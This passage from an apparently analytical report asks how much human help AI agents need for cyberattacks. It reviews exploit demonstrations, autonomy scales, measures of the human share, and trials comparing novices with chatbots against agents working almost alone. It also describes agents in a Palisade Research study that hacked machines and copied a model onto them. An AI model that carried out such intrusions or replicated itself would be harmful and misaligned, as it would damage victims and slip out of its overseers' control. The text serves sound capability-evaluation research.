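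Axios quotes Ziegler as saying that the models work best with a human whose skill matches the model's power. Ziegler's post says instead that live tests need a "body" with such skill, and describes software for interacting safely with a running website. XBOW sells that software, so it has a reason to stress the need. The difference matters to a forecast because an attacker can copy software far more easily than recruit an expert. But Ziegler also says that the model needs precise prompts and an explicit account of the threats to consider, which people would normally write.

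The developer's and the users' accounts mostly concern different jobs, so they conflict less than they appear to. A company defending its products has to decide which of many reported flaws to fix, and every false alarm takes up staff time, while an attacker needs only one flaw that works. Lee Klarich, Palo Alto Networks' product chief, told Axios that attackers would also have less to learn because they already specialize in exploiting software. That is a reason to expect more from skilled criminals using AI, but it doesn't show that an agent can carry out attacks without them.

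XBOW's tests give a better reason for caution about unattended attacks. Even when flaws were visible in the source code, the model performed worse without access to the live site than without the code. Many of Anthropic's most impressive results came from reading source code, but someone attacking a company often sees only the running system. The users' findings could also become outdated quickly. According to Axios, the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs official tests of Mythos Preview, has noted that more computing power can significantly improve a model's autonomous hacking without a new release.

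### Preparing an agent to work on a device

Physical devices require preparation that an agent cannot easily do. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, describes how the researcher Quentin Kaiser used an agent to look for flaws in a Netgear cable modem. Kaiser first arranged access to the hardware, connected a tool for analysing compiled programs, set up debugging and wrote guidance specific to the modem. The agent then did a significant share of the analysis and developed working exploits on the live device. PentesterLab does not identify the model or say how often Kaiser intervened during the run.

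Much of this kind of research is reinstalling software, waiting for restarts, reconnecting tools and collecting logs. PentesterLab argues that an agent doing these chores could make many more devices worth investigating, even if an expert still has to do the initial set-up. An exploit for a popular modem may work on every unpatched unit, so needing human help at the start would do little to limit the number of victims.

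People can also help before the model starts work, which is easier to miss. The security company Claroty used the term "hands-free" for research in which it gave Claude Opus 4.6 a software update from the manufacturer Zenitel, along with instructions and tools. Its researchers had already spent several hours on their own vulnerability analysis, which prompted them to try the same approach with the model. They knew that the approach could work on such a product, while an attacker starting with an unfamiliar device might spend days on one with nothing useful to find.

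### Known flaws, from 2024 to 2026

Researchers were already arguing in 2024 about how much of an agent's success came from the information it was given. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested agents on 15 real, publicly known flaws. The scaffold, only 91 lines of code, gave the agents a detailed prompt, a terminal, a web browser and web search. When given the official description of each flaw, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 13 of the 15 in at least one of five attempts, and 40% of all its attempts succeeded. The nine other models failed every time.

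Without the descriptions, GPT-4's success rate fell from 87% to 7%. Fang and colleagues concluded that their agent was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them. But without the descriptions it correctly identified a third of the flaws and exploited only one, so the descriptions apparently helped with more than finding flaws.

Chris Rohlf, a security researcher, suspected that the descriptions of the flaws had led the agent to ready-made attacks. In *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Rohlf (2024) found public exploits for 11 of the flaws, all linked from their entries in the US government's vulnerability database. An agent with a description and web search could probably have found them too. When Rohlf gave GPT-4 one of the descriptions without web access, it failed because the description left out a detail that the public exploits contained.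 One attempt on one flaw proves little, but Fang and colleagues had published neither their prompts nor the agent's output, so readers could not check whether the agent had copied the exploits. Testing it with the descriptions but without web search would have largely settled the question.

Later in 2024 a follow-up paper, whose abstract appears in Schneier on Security's *Using LLMs to Exploit Vulnerabilities*, reported that agents still did poorly on flaws they had not been told about, but that teams of agents could exploit some of them. The teams did better because researchers had built a better scaffold, which could divide up the work.

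By June 2026 Anthropic had run tests that dealt with Rohlf's main objection. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave models recent security patches and asked for working exploits. The models had no internet access, so they could not copy existing ones. Mythos Preview succeeded on 8 of 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 8 of 21 for the Windows kernel, where each exploit cost about $2,000 on average. The Windows flaws had become public after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Claude Opus 4.8, with its safeguards switched off, produced two of the Firefox exploits and none of the Windows ones.

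The models still had a lot of information. A patch shows roughly where the flaw is, and for Windows they also received Microsoft's advisory. Unlike a hint from a specialist, this help is available to any attacker on the day the patch appears, so it does not make the test less realistic for attacks on known flaws. Xiao and colleagues also say that a lone operator without specialised expertise could now turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon. Their experiment is weaker evidence for this claim, because Anthropic's specialists had built the test machines, the supporting scripts and the automatic grader. The Firefox tests also used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. Xiao and colleagues note that a real attacker would still have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

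### An agent that copies itself

In May 2026 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, demonstrated agents breaking into a computer and installing a working AI model and its scaffold there. In some runs the new copy went on to attack another machine. The team told a reporter that autonomous self-replication was "no longer hypothetical" (Min, 2026, *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B, a small model that anyone can download, each succeeded in 33%.

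No human intervened during the runs, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, but the researchers had deliberately made the target systems vulnerable. The Decoder adds that the environment was isolated and that the prompt told the agents to replicate, so the experiment tested whether they could, not whether they would choose to. The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and installed Qwen's instead, so the 81% figure is for copying a different and weaker model.

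Palisade also published a simulator that assumes agents would hack and spread as effectively outside the test as they did in it. The experiment doesn't support that assumption, because real networks have defenders and don't have deliberately planted vulnerabilities. It is more useful for comparing models. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded about 5% of the time, so in a year agents without human steering went from rarely succeeding to often succeeding against weak targets.

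### Which tasks people kept

The four best-documented cases divide the work as follows.

| Case | Target | Locating the flaw | Building the attack | Judging success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, known flaws | Researchers | Public description | GPT-4, perhaps from public exploits | Researchers |
| Carlini and colleagues, FreeBSD | Staff | Mythos Preview | Mythos Preview | Model, then human reviewers |
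| Xiao and colleagues, Windows | Researchers | Patch and advisory | Mythos Preview | Automatic grader |
| Kettle, websites | Kettle | AI, using Kettle's process | AI | Kettle's fixed code |

People chose the targets in every demonstration, but this is poor evidence that agents can't choose them, because researchers need permission to attack live systems and experiments need known conditions. Models have already made some smaller choices of the same kind. Anthropic had Mythos Preview rank source files by how likely they were to contain flaws, and pick the 40 most promising of 100 known Linux vulnerabilities. More than half of its attempts on those 40 produced working exploits.

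Framing ideas is harder to hand over to a model. Kettle's study is one example. PentesterLab describes another, the security firm elttam's work on the program Flowise, in which models were much more useful once a person had identified an interesting direction than when they had to find subtle bugs alone. Another firm, Calif, used OpenAI's Codex to speed up a long chain of attacks on WordPress, but someone still had to know which step should be possible next. These are experts describing the value of expertise, and none of them measured it. The FreeBSD case is a counterexample, because a one-paragraph request was enough. The difference may be that persistence helps when searching a large body of code for familiar kinds of mistake, while finding a new kind of attack requires somebody to notice that an odd result matters.

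People have automated much of the checking where a computer can recognise success, such as a crash or a change in a user's privileges. They still judge how much a finding matters, because models can overrate or underrate it. Mythos often exaggerated, but PentesterLab also describes a serious flaw in a web product called Vinyl Cache that one Claude agent missed and another dismissed as a recoverable crash. Further investigation showed that the flaw could be used to capture users' credentials. An attacker who relied on either agent's judgment would have missed a working attack.

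## Ways to measure the human share

Dozens of demonstrations are hard to compare task by task, so researchers and security companies have proposed autonomy scales, which reduce the division of work to a single level, and numerical measures, such as the share of actions the model performed. The same attack can look almost fully automated by one measure and heavily dependent on people by another.

### Autonomy scales

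Such scales are older than AI agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The car industry later adopted six levels of driving automation.

Mayoral-Vilches adapted the levels of driving automation to security tools. At Level 0 a person works without tools, and at Level 1 the tools carry out the person's commands. At Level 2 an AI system suggests a plan and the person executes it. A Level 3 system can complete an attack in well-defined situations but needs a person when something unexpected happens. A Level 4 system can carry out a whole security assessment with minimal human help, and a Level 5 system would handle every task in all conditions. Raters look mainly at which of four jobs the system does by itself: planning, scanning for flaws, exploiting them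 and mitigating them.

The scale is awkward for forecasting misuse because it includes mitigation. An agent that attacked companies unattended for weeks but repaired nothing might rate only Level 3, the same as a tool that often needs a person to step in. Raters could also disagree about human review. Mayoral-Vilches writes that a system requiring human clicks can rate no higher than Level 3, but places XBOW, whose findings people reviewed, at Levels 3–4. *CAI Fluency* (Mayoral-Vilches, Wachter and colleagues, 2025) later grouped the levels into AI as a tool (0–2), as a partner (2–4) and as an independent agent (4–5), so a Level 4 system can be either a partner or an independent agent.

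*COAST*, a scale from the security company Securify, classifies systems by who decides what happens next and what triggers human involvement. At CL0, a person starts every action. At CL1, the tool follows rules that people wrote in advance for one type of operation, and at CL2 it follows them through a chain of different operations. From CL3 upwards, the system decides its own next step. A CL3 system uses only the tools supplied, while a CL4 system can also build new ones that act on the target. A person approves high-impact actions at CL3 and CL4, but not at CL5.

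The step from CL3 to CL4 therefore depends on toolmaking, not on what people do. One rater could place an agent with a fixed set of tools and no approvals at CL3, while another could place it at CL5. Kettle's HTTP Terminator would also be hard to place, because its fixed four-stage process resembles CL2 while the agents working within it resemble CL4 or CL5. Securify also distinguishes a tool's maximum autonomy from the level at which people operate it in a particular job. The maximum matters more for forecasting misuse, because a criminal can switch off approvals that a law-abiding tester would leave on.

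Approvals are difficult to interpret. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They note that an agent that needs only a simple approval may be about as risky as one that needs none, and that inattentive users may approve whatever appears. A rater who sees only a log of approvals cannot tell whether anyone thought about them. It also helps to know why a person had to step in. With the penetration-testing agent in *AutoPentest* (2025), people had to do so only for safety reasons, whereas with ordinary ChatGPT they had to do so to make the process work at all.

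Sophos' *A double-edged bleeding edge* sorts malicious uses of AI into three categories. In AI-generated attacks, a model produces something, such as a script or a fake website, and a person takes over from there. In AI-augmented attacks, the model contributes during the attack, as when malware queries a language model for its next commands. In AI-orchestrated attacks, a person sets the goal and an agent carries out the steps. Raters classify an attack by what the AI contributed and when, but the categories overlap. An exploit written with a model's help could count as AI-generated or AI-augmented, and Sophos files different parts of a campaign against Mexican government organisations under AI-generated and AI-orchestrated. The AI-orchestrated category also covers agents that run an entire intrusion and agents that take over after a person has broken in.

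A system's autonomy level may reveal little about its ability, as *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) shows. It rates 47 offensive and 35 defensive systems from 0 (recommendations only) to 3 (autonomous from start to finish, with minimal or no human intervention).

| Level | Offensive systems | Defensive systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0, recommendations only | 0 | 5 |
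| 1, assistant to a human operator | 3 | 15 |
| 2, approval at critical points | 5 | 10 |
| 3, autonomous from start to finish | 39 (83%) | 5 (14%) |

These levels describe how much authority designers gave a system, not how well it works. Shahriar and colleagues attribute the difference between attack and defence partly to how much risk is acceptable, because a defensive agent that wrongly disconnects a computer can disrupt a business.

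Raters can also differ on how autonomous the same system is. The survey cites PentestGPT as an example of the trend towards fully autonomous attack tools, while Mayoral-Vilches puts it at Level 2, where a person must execute every action. Both papers place VulnBot at Level 3, which means it needs people for unexpected cases on Mayoral-Vilches's scale but hardly needs them at all on the survey's.

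### Actions and decisions

Numerical measures can differ just as much. In an invented example, a team and its agent break into a company's network in 1,000 recorded actions, and the model performs 900 of them. An investigator finds 20 decisions that changed the outcome, such as which machine to attack next or when to abandon an approach. People made 12 of them and the model made eight. The model's share is 90% by actions and 40% by decisions. The table adds four other measures of the same attack.

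| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Model's share of actions | 90% |
| Model's share of decisions that changed the outcome | 40% |
| Human interventions during the run | 12, or 1.2 per 100 actions |
| Expert time | 2 hours of steering, after 400 hours building the scaffold |
| Information in the hints | One hint that narrowed 1,024 web pages to one (10 bits) |
| Success when the team repeats the attack on a test copy | 7 of 10 runs with steering, 1 of 10 without |

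The model's share of actions shows how much labour it took over, which affects how many attacks a small group can run. Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80–90% of the work in a 2025 espionage campaign is probably closest to this measure. But the result depends on how investigators count actions. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of penetration testers working with and without AI, counted a scan of an entire range of addresses as one action when measuring how often testers strayed outside their authorised targets. Counting each address separately could turn the same scan into hundreds of actions.

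A struggling model can also raise its share of the actions by repeating steps that don't work, so a high share can reflect difficulty rather than ability. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested agents on professional software. On one group of tasks, a weaker model working alone averaged 44.6 steps and succeeded 6.7% of the time. When people could take over, it averaged 12.5 steps and succeeded 66.7% of the time.

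The share of decisions is closer to what a forecaster needs, but it relies more on judgement. A decision should be counted only if a different choice would have changed the outcome, and investigators often have to guess whether it would. If an investigator lists 20 decisions and credits 12 to people and 8 to the model, the model's share is 40%. If a second investigator added 20 smaller decisions by the model, its share would rise to 70%. If the model had in fact proposed three of the people's 12 decisions and they had only approved them, its share of the original 20 would be 55%. Counting also gives every decision equal weight, so a model could make 19 of the 20 and still have no chance of succeeding alone, because it would never have thought of the other one.

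Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, avoid this kind of list. They use a formula from *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018):

human share = H(Z | system) ÷ H(Z)

Z is the action finally taken. H(Z) is its entropy, which measures how uncertain an observer would be about the action in advance. H(Z | system) is the uncertainty left once the observer knows what the system detected, concluded and chose. The human share is 0 if that information always determines the action, and 1 if it does not reduce the uncertainty at all.

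For example, suppose an agent recommends attacking half of a large set of machines and skipping the rest, and a person reverses 11% of its recommendations in a way that nobody could predict from the agent's data. Knowing the agent's data then reduces the uncertainty about whether a machine is attacked from 1 bit to about 0.5, so the human share is about 50%. The share would be the same whether the person was correcting serious mistakes or choosing at random, because the formula measures people's influence on the result, not their usefulness. It also requires many repetitions under stable conditions, so Douer and Meyer say it is not feasible for a single past event. Their alternative for single events requires estimates of what the person would have concluded from only their own information and from only the system's information, which investigators of a crime would rarely have.

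### Interventions, expert time and hints

Counting interventions is easier. One formula in *Defining AI Agents* divides the number of interventions by the number of steps. An intervention may be an approval, a reversal or another correction, so a routine click counts as much as a suggestion that rescues the attack.

Yu and colleagues partly addressed this problem by classifying 1,131 interventions by 20 testers, who each worked with an agent for eight hours and intervened about seven times an hour. Two experts independently recorded whether the tester was approving an action, specifying the next step, asking for information or a check, correcting an error, supplying information or imposing a limit. They also recorded whether the agent then continued as before, added a new line of attack or switched to a different one. This shows which interventions changed the attack's direction, but not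 whether the agent would have changed direction without them.

The number of interventions also depends on the system's design. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) varied how many times an agent could fail at a crafting task, such as making a stone pickaxe, before it asked for help. Raising the limit from one failure to three cut the human share of the work on the pickaxe task from nearly 30% to 10%, although the agent was no more capable. Agents may also fail to ask for help when they should. In *ProSoftArena*, letting agents request help improved results only slightly because they seldom did so.

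More messages from people don't always mean more help. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, studied 41 people at a live capture-the-flag contest and found that novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. An analyst who treated every message as assistance would underestimate what the model could do with better instructions or none.

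Expert time is the most useful of these figures for estimating an attacker's costs. ProSoftArena recorded how long people operated the software as well as how often they intervened. But a specialist may take only ten seconds to give a hint that a novice never could, and may have watched for hours beforehand. Preparation time is also easy to leave out. In the invented attack, someone who reported only the time spent steering would report two hours and omit 400.

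Hints can be measured in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities, but a hint with more bits does not always help more. Telling an agent which of 1,024 pages contains the flaw supplies 10 bits, yet it may help little if the agent could check all the pages in a minute. Confirming that a strange result is a real flaw supplies only one bit, but it might determine whether the attack succeeds. Longer hints do not always help more either. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a study of reasoning problems, giving a model more of a worked solution did not consistently improve its results on 68–75% of the problems, because extra steps could distract it.

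Whether the model would have found the hint's content by itself matters more. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts advice to try factoring an expression, which the model might have thought of, with a hint that states the factors, which does the critical step for it. The value of a hint also depends on the stage of an attack. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), telling agents where a website's vulnerable pages were raised their success rate by about 12 percentage points on average. Once the agents were inside a network, a map of it made no difference, but adding hints about specific flaws raised the rate by about 13 points.

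### Help that an attacker can copy

None of these measures shows how often someone must supply the help again, which matters for misuse. In the invented attack, building the scaffold takes 400 hours once, and steering takes two hours per attack. Over N attacks, the human time per attack is 400/N + 2 hours. With 200 attacks, the scaffold and the steering each account for two hours per attack. With 10,000 attacks, the scaffold accounts for less than three minutes per attack, but the steering still takes two hours. The steering then totals 20,000 hours, roughly a year's work for ten specialists. An attacker who copies a finished scaffold also avoids the 400 hours of building it.

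When forecasting autonomous misuse, there is good reason to discount a demonstration less for help prepared in advance than for live steering. This does not apply to forecasts of unassisted capability, which assume a generic scaffold, because a tailored scaffold can account for much of a result. Shahriar and colleagues report that removing the coordinating layer from one multi-agent hacking system cut its first-attempt success rate by a factor of 13.

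However, a scaffold tailored to one kind of target may fail on others. If one target in five requires ten hours of adaptation, the average is two hours per attack. That is as much time as the steering takes, and most of the advantage of copying the scaffold disappears.

Two sets of contest results help to test this objection. *CTFusion* (2026) compared two scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, on an established set of hacking puzzles and in five live contests. EnIGMA's success rate fell from 16.3% on the established puzzles to 7.2% in the live contests, and D-CIPHER's fell from 12.6% to 5.3%. These drops seem to support the objection, but the live puzzles may have been harder, or the models may have seen solutions to the older ones during training. EnIGMA's success rate was still about a third higher than D-CIPHER's in the live contests, so its advantage seems to have carried over to new puzzles.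 The models tested were old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so their low success rates are a poor guide to how current models would perform.

Tang and colleagues ran four scaffolds with three Claude models on 17 previously unpublished puzzles. The best combination scored 4,900 of 7,700 points, enough for second place among the human teams. Results varied sharply between scaffolds, except with weaker models, where every scaffold did similarly poorly. A good scaffold can therefore work on unfamiliar puzzles if the model is strong enough. Puzzles still resemble one another more than companies' networks do, so the objection remains strongest for scaffolds built around a particular product or defence.

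Prepared help also varies in how many targets it can be reused on. Kettle's software works on thousands of websites, whereas Kaiser's guidance for analysing a Netgear modem would need replacing for a different device. Choosing a victim is also prepared help, and someone or something must do it for every attack, though it may take very little time.

Live steering can also become prepared help. If a specialist corrects the same mistake in several attacks, they can add the correction to the agent's instructions or redesign a tool to prevent it, as Kettle did. Forecasters should expect attackers to automate such repetitive interventions, so the larger discount for steering is most justified when each intervention responds to something new.

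### Running the attack again without the help

The most informative measure is the drop in success when researchers remove the help and run the attack again. In the invented example, success falls from seven runs in ten to one in ten. The rerun estimates the unassisted success rate directly, whereas with the other measures the forecaster still has to guess it. The estimate may be imprecise, since one success in ten runs is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. A failed rerun is also weak evidence of inability if the researchers removed an ordinary tool that any attacker would have.

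Researchers should remove several kinds of help together as well as separately. Suppose an agent with a written plan and a specialist succeeds 80% of the time. It succeeds 75% of the time without the plan, 75% without the specialist and 10% without either. Removing them one at a time would make each appear to add five percentage points, but together they add 70, because either can replace the other.

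Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. Testers then increase the user's involvement in stages until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The least involvement needed to reach that rate determines the agent's level of autonomy. Unlike scales based on design, this method bases the level on performance, but the result depends on the success rate the testers choose and on the user's skill.

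Such tests are practical when researchers control the target. Yu and colleagues, for instance, had the agent their testers had used attack the same network without them, and it failed to gain a foothold on any internal machine. Investigators of real attacks can seldom do the same. They have no right to repeat the attack on the victim, which has probably changed its defences. They rarely have the attackers' complete scaffold and instructions, and the model's developer may have updated or withdrawn the model. An AI company may have the attackers' exchanges with its model, and the victim has records of its own network, but neither normally knows what the attackers discussed among themselves. Securify warns that an autonomous system's reasoning is also lost if nobody logs it.

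Investigators could build a simulation, but that takes considerable work even with good records. *Memphis* (2026) simulated a real-world project in which an AI agent called Seb had tried to find parts and produce lamps. The researchers revised the simulator several times and checked whether new agents made the same mistakes as Seb. They then measured the value of a hint containing much of what Seb had to discover for itself. One model averaged 9.2 lamps per trial with the hint and 1.0 without it. To do this for a cyberattack, investigators would also have to simulate the victim's defenders and know which of the attackers' decisions to remove.

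## Experiments that vary the human help

In 2025 and 2026, several teams published experiments that varied the amount or kind of human help. Participants ranged from novices typing questions into a chatbot to a professional who had already solved the exercise.

### RAND's trial of people with chatbots

The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, to find out how much AI models help non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its 157 participants attempted challenges in network operations, in exploiting operating systems, and in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Half worked without AI, and the other half could use models including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's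 Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The challenges included three complete attack chains, each divided into questions. AI access generally made no statistically significant difference to the chains' completion rates, so chance alone could explain the differences. On the easiest chain, the estimated uplift was 18 percentage points for novices and 5 for participants with technical backgrounds. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI.

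A statistically insignificant result does not show that AI made no difference. Suppose half the participants were novices and about half of those novices finished the easiest chain. With about 39 novices in each group, the margin of error would be roughly 22 percentage points, so an estimated benefit of 18 points would be consistent with anything from a slight harm to a benefit of 40 points. Results on the harder chains are even less informative about uplift, because a trial can't distinguish two groups that both score close to zero.

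AI helped novices most on the first questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to start but did not help equally with every later step. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant. If AI enabled some weaker participants to finish slowly, the figures would understate how much time it saved everyone else.

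The models' safeguards also slowed some participants down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using a model without safeguards would not lose that time.

### The same challenges without the participants

In a retest published by RAND in June 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can run commands and read the results itself. Using the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, whereas the trial's participants had eight hours. The models cost less than $20 in total.

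The researchers used simple prompts with no meaningful security knowledge and intervened only to work around hung processes. Claude Code is a general-purpose scaffold, so the setup comes close to unassisted capability as defined earlier. These interventions hardly count as steering, since an ordinary program can detect and restart a stuck process.

One model used progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. At least one of the recorded times therefore doesn't measure an attack from a fresh start. Sperisen and colleagues treat the reuse as a finding in its own right, because a half-repaired system may be easier for the next agent to break into.

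They also conclude that it is reasonable to assume unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. No novices took part in the retest, so they infer this from how little the prompts contained. The inference is fair for the technical work but weaker for real attacks, because the researchers supplied targets they knew to be vulnerable and nobody was defending them. Sperisen and colleagues say that future tests need active defenders.

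### Why the trial did not limit what an agent could do

A participant with a chatbot could do worse than the model alone, because the participant could not step aside and let the model act. Participants had to carry out the chatbot's advice, describe the result and decide whether to keep going. A chain could fail because the model did not know the next step, but also because the participant asked a poor question, mistyped a command or gave up.

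This limits what a forecaster can infer from novices' failures. An earlier calculation treated failure with a specialist's help as strong evidence that a model could not finish a chain alone, because the help made success more likely. Suppose instead that a model able to finish a chain alone has only a 5% chance of getting a novice through it, while a model unable to do so has a 2% chance. The likelihood ratio of a novice's failure is then 0.95 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.97, so a 20% forecast that the model can finish the chain alone should fall only to about 19.5%.

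The campus hacking contest that Tang and colleagues studied provides more direct evidence that people can hold a model back. Participants used a chat assistant with three Claude models, and the researchers ran those models as agents on the same puzzles. The best agent would have placed second among the human teams, for less than $100 in model costs. The chat logs suggest why people added so little. Users most commonly pasted in the whole puzzle with an instruction such as "solve this". When the assistant suggested a command, they typically returned the command's output within 23 seconds, and they rejected fewer than 1% of the suggestions. The puzzles' author, who reviewed some of the logs, thought these users were merely an interface between the AI and the computer.

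The contest was not a perfectly matched comparison, because the agents had up to three attempts at each puzzle and the best one ran in a commercial security company's own scaffold. But the contest did hold the models constant. The two RAND studies tested only older models as chatbots and newer models as agents, so they can't separate the effect of newer models from the effect of switching from chatbot to agent.

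| Models | People using a chatbot | Agent running almost alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Nearly all failed the harder chains | Not tested |
| 2026 | Not tested | Solved every challenge |

The improvement between the two filled cells could come from better models, from letting the model act on its own, or from both. The people also changed, from recruited participants to the researchers running the study. Tang and colleagues' contest suggests that removing the chatbot user can make a large difference by itself. There is also evidence that the models improved. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that newer models can solve some of the company's private challenges that no model could previously solve under its test conditions.

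Anyone filling the empty cell for 2025 agents would have had to choose a scaffold, and that choice could have decided the result. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested agents and ten professionals on a live university network of about 8,000 machines, with permission. OpenAI's GPT-5 outscored five of the ten professionals in ARTEMIS, a scaffold the researchers had built for the purpose. It outscored two in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and came last in CyAgent, a simpler research scaffold. A version of ARTEMIS that combined models from several companies outscored nine of the ten.

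On the Cybench puzzles, however, GPT-5 scored almost the same in ARTEMIS (48.6%) as in CyAgent (45.9%). Lin and colleagues explain that ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep track of its work in a complex environment but adds no security knowledge. Prepared help of this kind can therefore be decisive on a large network even if it adds almost nothing on a short puzzle.

### Plans from an expert and plans from the agent

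Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026) at Canada's National Research Council varied the help more systematically in *Autonomous Adversary*. They built a simulated company network and two exercises in which the attacker already controls one machine and must reach a protected file on another. The second exercise involves more machines and more steps that depend on earlier ones.

The agents worked in three modes. In the expert-defined mode, a person gave the agent an ordered list of tasks and a test for each. In the self-scaffolded mode, the agent wrote its own list from the objective. In the fully autonomous mode, it also had to explore the network first, knowing only the objective and what it could see from its starting point. The table shows how many of the tasks on the list the agents completed.

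| Model | Exercise 1: expert plan | Exercise 1: own plan | Exercise 1: autonomous | Exercise 2: expert plan | Exercise 2: own plan | Exercise 2: autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
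| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

Mamun and colleagues conclude that an expert's plan raises completion rates. The effect is clearest for GPT-5.1, which finished the first exercise with the plan but completed two of ten tasks without it. Sonnet 4.5 needed 17 minutes with the plan and 199 minutes in the autonomous mode, where it also processed almost ten times as much text. No model completed the second exercise, even with the plan.

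The percentages are hard to compare across modes because agents that write their own task lists also decide what counts as a task. Gemini scored higher with its own plan than with the expert's in the first exercise, but it may only have set itself easier tasks. The percentages also don't show whether an attack succeeded. In the first exercise, Opus 4.5 completed 19 of its 20 tasks. It failed to obtain the administrator's credentials, but its attack succeeded because it found another route to the protected file and read it. Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of 20 tasks (80%) in the autonomous mode, but its attack failed because it didn't gain access to the final target.

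Each figure is also the best of several runs, so it is an upper bound. The gap between two best runs does not show how much a plan would improve a typical attempt.

A follow-up, *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, 2026), examined what had held the agents back in their best runs. Five language models judged each complete record. For four of the models used as agents, the paper compared how often the judges saw no meaningful change of approach after a failure. In the first exercise this was 5 of 20 judgments with the expert's plan, 15 of 20 with the agent's own plan and 20 of 20 in the autonomous mode. In the second exercise it was 20 of 20 with either plan and 12 of 15 in the autonomous mode, so the pattern didn't hold. Even with a list of the right tasks, the agents apparently didn't know what to do when one of those tasks failed. These are AI judgments about a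 small number of selected runs, and no human checked them, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

Lohrasbi and colleagues report that the plan was written by a penetration-testing specialist who had planned the exercises and solved them by hand. An attacker entering an unfamiliar network would not have a plan from someone who already knew the answer. The expert-defined runs are therefore good evidence about which steps a model can carry out, but the autonomous runs are more relevant to forecasts of unattended attacks.

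### PentestGPT with and without an operator

PentestGPT, the penetration-testing tool that earlier surveys rated so differently, has existed in an older, human-operated form and a newer, autonomous one. *Big Enough to Break Out* (Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues, 2026) tested the older form with Kimi K2.5, a model that anyone can download, and the newer form with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, using three publicly available practice machines.

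| Practice machine | Older system with operator | Newer autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Metasploitable 2 | Solved in 5 of 5 trials | Solved in 3 of 3 |
| Bob | 0 of 1, with 7 of 14 steps completed | Solved in 3 of 3 |
| Tr0ll | 0 of 2, with 9 and 7 of 14 steps completed | Solved in 3 of 3 |

Although the older system is usually described as having a "human in the loop", its operator in this experiment only ran the commands that the model proposed and returned the output. The researchers did not allow the operator to choose actions, correct the model or change its plan. The older system's failures are therefore not evidence that the model would have failed with an expert's guidance.

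Guidance might have worked in the three failed trials. Lovelace and colleagues reviewed them and found that each record already contained information pointing towards a solution. In one, the model had found a file whose name was the password it needed, but mistook the decoy text inside for the password. A specialist watching the run might have corrected this in a sentence.

The comparison also does not measure the effect of removing the operator, because the model, the scaffold and the memory system changed too. The machines have published solutions, which either model may have seen in training. The trial counts leave out runs that ended because of a technical fault, a provider's refusal or a limit reached while the agent was still making progress. Lovelace and colleagues therefore describe their results as a progression and do not claim to know its cause.

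The newer system did worse on a longer target. Claude Opus 5 made three attempts on a practice machine called Enigma and reached its limit of 60 decisions each time without gaining a foothold. The final record of two of the runs contains no attempt at exploitation. The agent kept dividing the same two services into smaller things to examine. It never repeated a task with the same objective, so it had not forgotten its earlier findings. Lovelace and colleagues suspect that such agents are limited by planning, which the operators of the older system had been told not to interfere with. Nobody tested whether a short human instruction would have made these runs succeed.

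### Choosing where to attack

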